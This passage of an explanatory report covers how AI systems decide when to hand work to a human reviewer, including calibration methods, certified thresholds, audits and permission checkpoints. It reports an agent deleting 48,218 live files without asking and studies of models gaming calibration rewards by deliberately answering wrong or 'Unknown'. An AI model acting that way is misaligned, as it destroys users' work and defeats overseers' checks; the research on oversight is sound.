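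Without any inserted sentence, the models asked for help somewhat more often on problems they would get wrong than on problems they would get right, with a median gap of 5.6 points. In a further test, the prompt offered a free expert who would return a correct worked answer. The cost formula then puts the threshold at 1, so a model should answer alone only if it is certain. The models still answered alone on 19% to 96% of problems, depending on the model and the question set.

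In all these tests the models chose between answering and calling a tool. They may treat asking a person differently, for example because they learned in training not to bother the user.

### The deletion of 48,000 files

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. That post is the only source for the account, and the site later described it as deleted.

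SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains the cause most clearly. The agent was repairing software for analysing historical stock-options data, which included rebuilding a testing environment. The project contained Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to files stored elsewhere. The agent treated them as real folders and so deleted live files outside the testing environment. A French report, *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, attributes the error to a clean-up script that the agent had written. The deletion also damaged the project's local Git repository, which holds the history of its files, so the developer couldn't restore them from there.

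The agent was wrong about which files the script would delete, and nothing in the reports suggests that it suspected this. An instruction to ask when unsure would therefore probably not have helped. The case is an example of a mistaken belief that triggered no handoff, but it doesn't show whether the agent's confidence was badly calibrated in general, because the reports give no confidence value for the deletion and even a well-calibrated agent is sometimes wrong.

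The script ran so fast that a person had almost no time to step in. At about 470 files a second, someone who needed ten seconds to notice and stop it would have lost about 4,700 files. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the agent apologised afterwards, but the apology came too late to help the developer.

### What users complain about

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, looked for such failures in 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They used a language model to help identify 6,623 descriptions of an agent handling a task in a way its user didn't want. In 276 of them (4.2%), the agent took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking. In 81 (1.2%), it asked when it should have continued.

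Complaints that agents asked too little were more than three times as common as complaints that they asked too much. This fits the benchmarks, where most models act too readily, but the true ratio could be higher or lower. Users notice a needless question at once but may not notice a missing one until something breaks, so posts may understate how often agents fail to ask. Posts may also overstate it, because people are more likely to write about a deleted project than about an unnecessary prompt.

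Mittal and colleagues warn against reading the counts as frequencies, and their survey supports the warning. They showed 73 experienced users short descriptions of the failures and asked which ones they had encountered. The resulting ranking had almost no correlation with the ranking on Reddit (0.03). The users also rated the most serious kinds of failure as the hardest to notice. To measure how often deployed agents stop to ask, researchers would need logs of ordinary runs, including those in which the agent asked at the right time and nobody had a reason to post about it.

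## Correcting the confidence signal

Developers who find that a model's confidence scores are wrong can adjust them after training or train the model to give better ones. They can also keep the scores and set the handoff threshold by counting errors on held-out cases, which have known outcomes and were not used in training.

### Adjusting scores after training

Platt scaling fits a curve from old confidence scores to new ones. It uses the logit of each score, ln(c/(1 − c)), which is 0 for a confidence of 0.5 and 2.94 for 0.95. The procedure has four steps:

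1. Run the model on held-out cases and record its confidence c and whether each answer was right.
2. Convert each confidence to its logit, z.
3. Find the numbers a and b for which σ(az + b) best predicts the outcomes. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns a logit back into a probability. "Best" means the lowest average of −ln(q), where q is the probability given to what really happened.
4. Apply the same a and b to every new case, leaving the model itself unchanged.

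Temperature scaling fits only one number, the temperature T, which divides every class score before the softmax. The earlier example had scores of 4, 1 and 0 and a confidence of 0.94. With T = 2, the scores become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence falls to 0.74. The same class still has the highest score, so the answer doesn't change. Developers choose T on held-out cases by the same criterion as in step 3.

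Guo and colleagues popularized temperature scaling in 2017. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, it cut the expected calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%. Matrix scaling, a more flexible correction with about 10,000 numbers to fit, raised the error to 25.5% because it overfitted the held-out images. Guo and colleagues suggested that large networks were overconfident because, once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce its training loss further only by becoming more confident.

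That work suggested that more accurate networks would be worse calibrated, but the trend didn't last. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image models and found that some of the newest and most accurate families were also among the best calibrated. Their advantage remained after temperature scaling. Calibration still worsened as image corruption increased, but more slowly in the newer families.

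The fitting step can go wrong if the held-out set is too small. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that if the model makes no errors on that set, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which pushes every confidence to 1. A developer who fits the temperature on 30 easy cases could therefore make an overconfident model even more overconfident. The paper suggests requiring the temperature to be at least 1, so that scaling can never raise confidence.

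Sometimes another confidence signal is already well calibrated and needs no correction. *LoMASA* (Liu and Du, 2026) describes a sales assistant that decides whether to commit to a price quote, commit with conditions, or hold. On simulated quotes, the probabilities that its language model gave to these options had a calibration error of 0.016, compared with 0.125 for the confidence the same model stated in words. The option probabilities also ranked errors better. Temperature scaling did not reduce their calibration error, which was 0.018 afterward.

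### What rescaling leaves unchanged

Taking the logit of each confidence score, multiplying it by a positive a, adding b and applying σ all preserve the order of the answers by confidence, so the AUROC doesn't change. The same holds for temperature scaling of a single confidence score, where a is 1/T and b is 0.

With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change how cases rank by confidence, because confidence depends on the top class's lead over each of the other classes. Suppose the top class's logit exceeds the other two by 1 and 12 in one case, and by 2 and 2 in another. The confidences are 0.73 and 0.79. At a temperature of 4, they become 0.55 and 0.45, so the first case now ranks higher.

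*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) proves the general result for strictly increasing corrections and shows how much it matters in practice. In the study, each of 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters answered school science questions from ARC-Challenge and questions about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA, and stated a confidence with each answer. The table gives four of the 22 combinations of model and question set.

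| Model and questions | Accuracy | Calibration error before | After temperature scaling | After Platt scaling | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, ARC | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.262 | 0.030 | 0.516 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | 69.2% | 0.211 | 0.080 | 0.030 | 0.581 |
| Gemma 3 12B, ARC | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.050 | 0.051 | 0.509 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, ARC | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.655 |

Temperature scaling fails on the smallest Gemma model because it can't lower a confidence from above 0.5 to below it. Dividing a positive logit by the temperature T leaves it positive. If every confidence is above 0.5 and the model is right only 25.5% of the time, the calibration error can't fall below about 0.245. Platt scaling replaces the logit z with az + b, and a negative b can make a positive logit negative. With a = 1 and b = −4, a stated confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.26, close to the real success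 rate.

The Gemma model's corrected confidence scores are still useless for deciding which answers to hand off, because their AUROC is near 0.5. The 12-billion-parameter version is right far more often, but its scores are no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. After Platt scaling, most of its scores probably lie near 0.89, so a threshold of 0.95 would send almost all its answers to a reviewer.

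A correction also has to match the task. For Qwen2.5 7B, the best temperature was 0.97 on ARC, which has science questions, and 8.94 on TruthfulQA, which has questions about misconceptions. A stated confidence of 0.95 should therefore stay at 0.95 on ARC but fall to 0.58 on TruthfulQA. An assistant that receives both kinds of question needs to know which kind it has before it can choose a correction.

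### How training inflates confidence

Mattei and Loureiro note that language models are fairly well calibrated after pretraining, when they learn to predict text, but that later reinforcement learning makes their calibration worse. In reinforcement learning, each update makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. For mathematics or factual questions, developers often give a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If the model has a 20% chance of guessing correctly, a guess earns 0.2 on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so training favours guessing. A right answer earns 1 whatever confidence the model states, so the reward does nothing to correct overconfidence.

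Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. After training, the calibration error and the Brier score were both 0.37 and the AUROC was 0.50, which is what a model with that accuracy would score if it claimed to be certain of every answer. The calibration error had fallen from 0.53, but the improvement seems to come from the higher accuracy. On six other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed, the calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

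Training on human preferences adds another pressure toward overconfidence. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices and then scores the language model's output. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested how reward models respond to stated confidence. They attached a random high confidence score (7 to 10) to one copy of an answer and a random low score (0 to 3) to another, then compared the rewards. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the high-confidence copy, even when people had rejected the answer.

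The bias may be more against doubt than in favour of certainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements that explicitly expressed certainty 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86. The human annotators showed no preference for expressions of certainty but were biased against expressions of uncertainty. A model trained on such scores learns to leave out hedges that could warn a reviewer.

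Leng and colleagues proposed two repairs. PPO-M trains the reward model to prefer high confidence on answers people chose and low confidence on answers they rejected. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence statement, scores the answer, and compares this score r with a running average m of recent scores. The final reward is

r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5),

where s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. Suppose the average is 3. An answer that scores 4 earns 4.8 with a confidence of 0.9 and only 3.2 with a confidence of 0.1. An answer that scores 2 earns 1.2 with the high confidence and 2.8 with the low one.

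In the researchers' own tests, both repairs reduced calibration error compared with ordinary training. PPO-M reduced it by 6.4 percentage points for Llama3-8B on school mathematics problems. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) reports much less benefit on trivia questions. The calibration error was 0.33 with PPO-M and 0.36 with PPO-C, compared with 0.35 when a model without either repair was asked for its confidence. One possible reason is that the repairs rely on the reward model's score instead of a check of the facts, so a false answer with a high score still earns a higher reward when the model states it confidently.

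### Rewarding accurate confidence

When a program can check answers, the reward can depend directly on whether the confidence was right. Damani and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and its reward is

R = y − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The subtracted term is the Brier score of that answer.

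Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states 1.0, the penalty is 0 when it is right and 1 when it is wrong, so the expected penalty is 0.40. If it states 0.60, the expected penalty is

0.6 × (0.60 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.60 − 0)² = 0.096 + 0.144 = 0.24.

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is smallest when q equals p. The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p), or p². Because p² rises with p, the model earns the highest expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove that the same reward favours both accuracy and calibration.

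The table compares this reward with the ordinary one after training on HotpotQA. The other tasks are the average of six datasets.

| Measure | Before training | Correctness reward only | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HotpotQA | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error on HotpotQA | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| AUROC on HotpotQA | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Calibration error on other tasks | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
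| AUROC on other tasks | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

Unlike Platt scaling, RLCR improved the ranking as well as the scale, so it could help a handoff rule choose better cases. The better ranking carried over to new tasks, but calibration carried over less well, with an average error of 0.21. Overconfidence of that size would give an answer with a 75% chance of being right a confidence of 0.96, above a handoff threshold of 0.95. Training on mathematics gave a similar result, with an error of 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 elsewhere. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the error on new tasks often remains high and that the model may give high confidence to several contradictory answers.

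Under RLCR, the model also writes an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a confidence score. Prompting the ordinarily trained model to do the same reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. With RLCR's reward but no written analysis, the error was 0.09. Most of the gain therefore came from the reward, which fits the mixed results of bug-finding prompts for coding agents.

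A separate classifier can provide much of the same improvement. Damani and colleagues trained a second model to predict whether the ordinarily trained model's answers were right. On HotpotQA, it had a calibration error of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.66, close to RLCR's results. On mathematics, its AUROC of 0.78 was better than RLCR's 0.67. Its ranking transferred less well, with an AUROC of 0.58 on the other tasks after training on HotpotQA. This approach also requires running two large models.

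### Confidence reward hacking

A small change to the reward can encourage wrong answers. If developers drop the correctness term and reward only the Brier score, an answer with a 60% chance of being right loses at least 0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 loses nothing. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell almost to zero.

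Keeping the correctness term isn't always enough. Suppose developers double RLCR's penalty to discourage overconfidence more strongly. The best expected reward for an honest attempt becomes

p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1),

which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. For a question with a 30% chance of success, the attempt earns −0.12 on average and a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0. The model gains by giving up on every question it is more likely to get wrong than right.

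Tan and colleagues tested this on a version of HotpotQA in which some questions lack a paragraph needed to answer them. The logarithmic reward in the table adds ln(q) to the reward for a right answer and ln(1 − q) to the reward for a wrong one.

| Reward | Accuracy on easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness with doubled penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
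| Correctness with logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With the doubled penalty, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. Some models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The logarithmic reward did more damage, as expected in theory, because giving up has a higher expected reward than trying any question with less than about a 65% chance of success. Hacking didn't appear everywhere. The doubled penalty barely changed accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but reduced it to nearly zero on a harder set.

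If a model doesn't answer doubtful questions, the reviewer has no draft answer to check, and if this happens during training, the model can't learn to solve those questions. These drawbacks remain even under a handoff rule with a high threshold, which would send the questions to a reviewer anyway. The model would have handed off all of the harder mathematics problems.

Tan and colleagues give conditions under which a reward can't favour wrong answers, and RLCR's reward meets them. Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee that training succeeds. Another reward that met them reached only 33% accuracy on the easier problems in the harder mathematics set, compared with 53% for the correctness-only reward. Bani-Harouni and colleagues avoid favouring wrong answers by training confidence separately from answering. Their model first writes an answer, which then stays fixed, and the reward applies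 only to the confidence statement that follows. The model can't increase its reward by giving a worse answer, so a purely logarithmic reward is safe in this setup.

### Certifying a threshold

Even without good calibration, an organisation can limit errors by testing a threshold on held-out cases and counting the mistakes among those the system would have accepted. Liu and Du set their sales assistant's thresholds this way, choosing the lowest at which no more than 10% of accepted held-out decisions were wrong. On new test data, 10.6% of the commitment choices the assistant made alone were wrong. The small excess may be due to chance, but a threshold that only just meets a limit on one sample can easily fail to meet it on the next.

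A certificate adds a margin for chance. Suppose the organisation wants to show, with 95% confidence, that at most 1% of accepted cases are wrong. It fixes a threshold in advance and checks n accepted cases without finding an error. If the real error rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean record would be 0.99ⁿ, and with a higher error rate it would be lower still. The organisation therefore needs

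0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05,

which gives n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) = 298.1, or 299 cases. If the system accepts 40% of all cases, that means about 750 labelled cases in total. A single error among the accepted cases raises the requirement from 299 to 473.

The Clopper-Pearson bound extends this calculation to any number of errors. Given k errors among n accepted cases, the bound is the error rate at which the chance of seeing k or fewer errors is 5%. With 95% confidence, the real rate is no higher than that.

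Testing several thresholds and keeping the best one makes it more likely that a threshold passes by chance. One correction divides the permitted 5% chance of a false pass by the number of thresholds tested. With 20 thresholds, each is allowed a 0.25% chance, and the number of error-free cases needed to support a 1% limit on the error rate rises from 299 to 597.

Shen applied this method to the 22 combinations of small model and question set, with 200 held-out questions for each. At an error limit of 20%, only three combinations received a certified threshold.

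| Model and questions | Share answered automatically | Error rate on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, ARC | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ARC | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

No combination passed at a limit of 10%, even though the largest Qwen model had a real error rate of 8.1% on ARC. With only 200 questions, the method couldn't rule out a rate above 10%. Even if all 200 answers were accepted and correct, the lowest limit it could certify would be about 1.5%, before any correction for testing several thresholds. Many of the costs considered earlier require much stricter limits than the 20% that three combinations met.

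### KnowNo and sets of possible actions

Conformal prediction uses held-out cases to decide how many answers to keep open. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to robots in a system called KnowNo. In one example, a person tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The system handles the request in these steps:

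1. A language model writes four possible actions, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. The system keeps every option whose probability is at or above a cut-off.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose.

The cut-off comes from held-out scenarios in which people have marked the right action. In the basic version, with 400 scenarios and a target success rate of 85%, the system ranks the scenarios by the probability the model gave to the right action, from highest to lowest. The probability in 341st place becomes the cut-off. Suppose it is 0.2. If the plastic bowl has a probability of 0.55 and the metal one 0.30, both stay in the set and the robot asks. If the plastic bowl has 0.90, only it stays in the set and the robot acts. Ren and colleagues set the cut-off slightly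 lower, keeping more options in the set, so that the guarantee holds with 99% confidence for the particular scenarios they had collected.

In the kitchen tests, the robot's plans were right 87% of the time, against a target of 85%, and it asked for help in 67% of scenarios. Without help, 62% of its plans were right. A simpler rule that added up the model's uncorrected probabilities needed help in 81% of scenarios to match KnowNo's success rate. When the researchers switched to GPT-3.5, whose bias towards certain option letters made its confidence less reliable, the robot asked for help in 86% of scenarios, but its plans still succeeded 87% of the time.

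The target covers all scenarios together, including those in which a person helps, so it doesn't limit the error rate when the robot acts alone. If the robot asks for help in 67 of 100 scenarios and 15 plans fail, all 15 failures could be among the 33 it handled alone, an error rate of 45%. An organisation that cares mainly about unreviewed mistakes needs a bound on the error rate among accepted cases, like Shen's.

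KnowNo's guarantee also depends on the person choosing correctly when asked, and it covers the plan but not the robot's movements. In the kitchen, 87% of the robot's plans were right, but it completed the task in only 76% of scenarios.

### When new cases differ from the held-out ones

Certified thresholds and KnowNo both assume that cases are independent and that new cases come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. Ren and colleagues extended KnowNo to multi-step plans, in which one action affects what the robot sees next, by treating each whole sequence as a single case. The sequences still have to resemble the held-out ones.

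Shen chose confidence thresholds to meet a 20% error limit on ARC, then used them on TruthfulQA. All five models exceeded the limit, by between 1.3 and 30.6 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B answered 96% of the TruthfulQA questions and got about half of those wrong. Fitting a separate temperature for each question set brought Gemma 3 12B from 12.6 points over the limit to 0.9, but Llama stayed about 30 points over because its confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

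Some methods try to prepare for changes in the data. In *Calibrated Selective Classification*, Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) trained a second model to reject cases in which the first model's confidence was likely to be wrong. Such a model could accept a reliable prediction that a patient has a 30% risk of cancer, and reject a prediction of 5% that can't be trusted. They trained it on many altered versions of the original data, each with a different simulated change, and tested it on changes it had not seen. Its calibration error on accepted cases, averaged over different acceptance rates, was 18–25% lower than with the usual confidence-based rules. The researchers don't guarantee this improvement for new kinds of change, because it depends on how well the simulated changes represent them.

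A certificate for the new conditions requires new labelled cases. If a hospital replaces its scanner and wants to keep its 1% limit, doctors have to check at least 299 accepted images from the new machine, even though the system was meant to spare them from reading accepted images.

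## Handoff rules that do not depend on the model's confidence

A confidence threshold doesn't send a case to a reviewer when the model is confidently wrong, but other rules still can. A support gate hands off inputs that seem unlike the training data, and a checkpoint by consequence requires a person's approval for irreversible actions. Random audits send a share of confident decisions to a reviewer. An independent check tests the model's work or compares it with a second model's.

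### A support gate on the Columbia River

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) tested a support gate on a model that uses weather and river-flow data to predict whether the Columbia River is above 18°C, which can harm salmon. The model was trained on days before 2011 and was right on 92.7% of test days from 2015 onwards. The paper's illustrative costs are 100 for missing a warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review.

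These costs produce two thresholds for calling a perfect reviewer. When the model predicts a safe day, the only possible error is a miss, so the call is worth making if the risk of error is above 1/100. When it predicts a warm day, the only possible error is a false alarm, so the risk must be above 1/3.

Yu and colleagues compared Chow's rule, which uses the model's own probability, with EcoTrust. EcoTrust uses a second, learned model to estimate the risk of error from six groups of signals, including confidence and disagreement within an ensemble. It also has a support gate.

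| Rule, on the original river | Days reviewed | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule | 31.0% | 0.416 |
| EcoTrust | 44.0% | 0.567 |
| No review, but a cut-off that allows for the costs | 0% | 0.596 |
| Review every day | 100% | 1.000 |

EcoTrust's risk model ranked errors slightly better than confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.889 against 0.869, but its decisions had a higher cost. They depended on accurate estimates of risks around 1%, and the risk model had learned from only 1,195 days of data, with about 98 errors. EcoTrust did help when the researchers artificially inflated the predictive model's confidence, which raised the cost of Chow's rule to 1.478, compared with 0.566 for EcoTrust. But across 12 other models, recalibrating the confidence on the same data worked about as well as using all six groups of signals.

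### The distance test and the risk floor

The gate uses the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a set of readings is, including how they combine:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

Here x is the day's readings, μ is their averages in the training data, and Σ records how much each reading varies and how the readings vary together. For two readings measured in standard deviations from their averages, with a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes

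d² = (x₁² − 2ρx₁x₂ + x₂²) / (1 − ρ²).

Suppose the day's highest and lowest air temperatures have a correlation of 0.8. If both are 2 standard deviations above average, d² is 4.4. If the high is 2 standard deviations above average and the low is 2 below, d² is 40. In both cases, each reading is equally unusual on its own, but a very hot day with a very cold night is a much rarer combination.

The gate's cut-off is the distance within which 95% of the training days fall. In the two-reading example, that would be about 6 if the readings were normally distributed, so only the second day would be flagged. For a flagged day, EcoTrust raises the estimated risk of error to 1/2 if it was lower. If the reviewer is perfect, a risk of 1/2 is enough for a handoff whenever an error costs more than twice as much as a review. Both kinds of error here cost more than that, so every flagged day goes to the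 reviewer however confident the model is.

The floor protects less if the reviewer makes mistakes. Suppose the model gives a flagged day a 0.9 probability of being warm. At the floor, acting has an expected loss of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If the reviewer is wrong 5% of the time, handing off has an expected loss of 1 + 0.05 × (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 3) = 5.5, because the reviewer may dismiss a real warm day. Under the rule, the model therefore acts, based on its own estimate of 0.9, which may be meaningless on an unfamiliar river.

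### Ten other stations

Yu and colleagues then used the same model at ten other river stations without retraining it. The model was wrong on 33.6% to 82.8% of days, depending on the station, but Chow's rule handed off only 8.2% to 35.6%. The gate flagged every day at every station, so EcoTrust sent every day to a reviewer, for a loss of 1 per day. With a perfect reviewer, EcoTrust had the lowest loss at eight stations. A learned deferral method had a lower loss than EcoTrust on the Clearwater and Snake rivers, and Chow's rule did not have the lowest loss at any station.

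The gate could detect that the stations were unfamiliar but not which days needed a reviewer. When the researchers required every policy to review exactly half the days, with a reviewer who was right 95% of the time, the average daily cost was 1.773 with EcoTrust, 1.778 with Chow's rule and 1.865 with no review. An organisation that can't review everything would gain almost nothing by using EcoTrust instead of Chow's rule. It would get more use from the gate as a warning to collect local data before relying on the model.

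The study had no human reviewers, and the effect of handoff depends heavily on the reviewer's accuracy. On the original river, EcoTrust's handoffs improve accuracy only if the reviewer is right on more than 93.05% of them, which is the model's own accuracy on those days. In simulations, a reviewer with 90% accuracy lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, and one with 95% accuracy raised it to 93.6%.

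A gate of this kind can't detect a change in how inputs relate to outcomes. Suppose a new dam upstream releases cold water from the bottom of its reservoir. The weather and flow readings look the same as before, so they pass the gate, but the river is now colder than the model predicts. The gate can also miss a change in the inputs that its features don't reflect. For example, a distance test would work poorly with the satellite-image encoders that produced similar features for clear and cloudy scenes.

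### Checkpoints by consequence

A support gate also does not protect against serious mistakes that an agent makes in a familiar setting. A checkpoint by consequence does, because it depends on how much harm a mistake could do, not on how likely the mistake seems.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and is confident about all of them, but 4% are wrong. For 950 of the actions, an error costs 5 to repair. The other 50 are irreversible, and an error there costs 500. Reviewing an action costs 1. The table compares acting on everything with requiring approval for the irreversible actions.

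| Policy | Reviews | Errors in reversible actions | Errors in irreversible actions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on everything | 0 | 190 | 1,000 | 1,190 |
| Checkpoint, perfect reviewer | 50 | 190 | 0 | 240 |
| Checkpoint misses one irreversible action in ten | 45 | 190 | 100 | 335 |
| Checkpoint, reviewer catches 13.6% of errors | 50 | 190 | 864 | 1,104 |

A working checkpoint limits the damage from overconfidence because no single unreviewed error can cost more than 5. If 20% of the actions were wrong instead of 4%, taking every action without review would cost 5,950, while using the checkpoint with a perfect reviewer would cost 1,000. Approval has to come before the action, since it is too late to ask once a flight has been cancelled.

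Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that sorts actions partly by consequence. The agent can read and search files freely. It can also edit files inside the project, because developers can review those changes through version control. Most other actions, including shell commands and changes outside the project, go to a separate classifier that can block them.

Sorting fails when the system misjudges an action's effects. Anthropic lists cases in which an agent mistakes a shared resource for a test copy. The agent that deleted 48,000 files made a similar mistake about which files were in its testing environment, so a checkpoint that relied on the agent's own description might have classed the deletion as harmless. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 paper on file damage by agents, points out that a command such as "python3 setup.py" looks routine but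 can run any code in the script.

Steps that are each acceptable can also cause harm in combination. Making an empty folder public may be harmless, and so may copying a customer list into a folder, but doing both with the same folder can publish the list. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that approving actions one at a time can't reveal this, and proposes showing reviewers the combined effect.

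### Approval by habit

The 13.6% in the table comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In a study of 1,053 paid testers, one permission prompt in each coding session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic also used the results to justify replacing these prompts with its own product. But real users also approve 97% of permission prompts.

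Other evidence suggests that approval is a weak safeguard. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote rules for when an agent should ask them. Agents under these rules took 148 actions that went beyond their task, and users had approved 133 of them. In the file-damage study, user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts.

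Adding more checkpoints can make each one less effective. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, so people may pay more attention to a few larger decisions, though they may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests showing in the permission prompt whether an action can be undone and asking for extra confirmation if it can't.

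A handoff rule can combine consequence with confidence, provided it checks consequence first. An example rule in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) sends every highly critical task to full review, whatever the confidence. Other tasks get full review if confidence is below 0.70 and a spot check if it is from 0.70 up to 0.85. Tasks at 0.85 or above go unreviewed or are sampled for review. Shahid and colleagues note that their protocol can't protect against a person who approves without reading.

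### Random audits

Having a human review a random sample of the confident cases shows how often the system is wrong on them, which a threshold alone cannot show. Suppose a system accepts 10,000 cases and 4% of them are wrong. A reviewer who checks a random 5%, or 500 cases, will find about 20 errors, for an estimated error rate of 4% and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.5% to 6%. If the system's average confidence on these cases was 0.99, the audit shows that it is overconfident.

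The audit also helps the organisation decide whether to keep the threshold. If an error costs 50 times as much as a review, acting without review is worthwhile only when the error rate is below 2%. The whole interval is above 2%, so on average these cases should go to a reviewer. The audit is mainly useful for estimating the error rate, since its 500 reviews find 20 errors and leave about 380 in the unchecked cases.

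Random audits are a poor defence against rare disasters because rarer failures take far more audits to detect. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calculates that 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure when the failure rate is 25%. The same chance requires 113 audits at a 4% failure rate and about 46,000 at one failure in 10,000.

An estimate of the model's miss rate has to account for some cases being more likely to be reviewed than others. *PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest in which a model passes some doubtful posts automatically and sends the rest to reviewers. Reviewers normally check everything the model sends them but only a sample of what it passes. Suppose they find 340 bad posts among those the model sent, and 3 in a 5% sample of those it passed. Each of those 3 represents 20 bad posts,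 so the model missed an estimated 60 out of 400, or 15%. Counting only the bad posts that reviewers found would give 3/343, or less than 1%.

With this weighting, Gao and colleagues estimated a miss rate of 13.18% for the deployed model, slightly below the previous system's, while the share of posts passed automatically rose from 20.5% to 42.0%. They also tested ways of retraining the model on past reviews. On one month's data, with half the posts passed automatically, a model retrained on its own observed errors missed 71.9% of bad posts, compared with 15.6% for one retrained on a random selection.

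### Letting audits set the threshold

Audits can also adjust the threshold automatically. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, review every case below the threshold and a random share γ of those above it. They aim for a fixed share α of the AI's errors to escape review. After each error that a reviewer finds, the threshold changes by

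η(1 − π − α)/π,

where η is the step size and π is the chance that the case would be reviewed.

Suppose the spot-check rate γ is 5% and the target share of errors that escape review, α, is 10%. An error found in a spot check raises the threshold by 0.85/0.05 = 17 steps, because it represents about 20 similar errors. Below the threshold, humans check every case (π = 1), and each error they find lowers the threshold by 0.1 steps. If too many errors are escaping, the threshold rises until their share is back near 10%.

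The guarantee holds however bad the confidence scores are. If they contain no information, the system has to review about 90% of cases to keep the share of errors that escape at 10%, so poor scores lead to more review instead of more escaped errors. But the guarantee only becomes useful after many errors. The gap between the actual share of escaped errors and the target can be as large as (1/η + 1/γ)/n, where n is the expected number of AI errors. With η at 0.01 and γ at 5%, that is 120/n, or 3 percentage points after 4,000 errors. At a 4% error rate, reaching 4,000 errors would take 100,000 cases. Gibbs and colleagues also assume that the auditor is always right.

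### Independent checks

An independent check can examine every case without using a person's time on each one. Automated tests, for example, show whether a software patch does what the tests specify, regardless of how confident the agent is. They can't detect faults they don't cover. If the same model writes both the patch and the tests, a misunderstanding of the request can affect both.

A second model can check work that has no automated test, and the system can call a person when the two disagree. Suppose each model is wrong on 8% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.08², or 0.64%, of questions, and they disagree on 92% of the questions the first model gets wrong.

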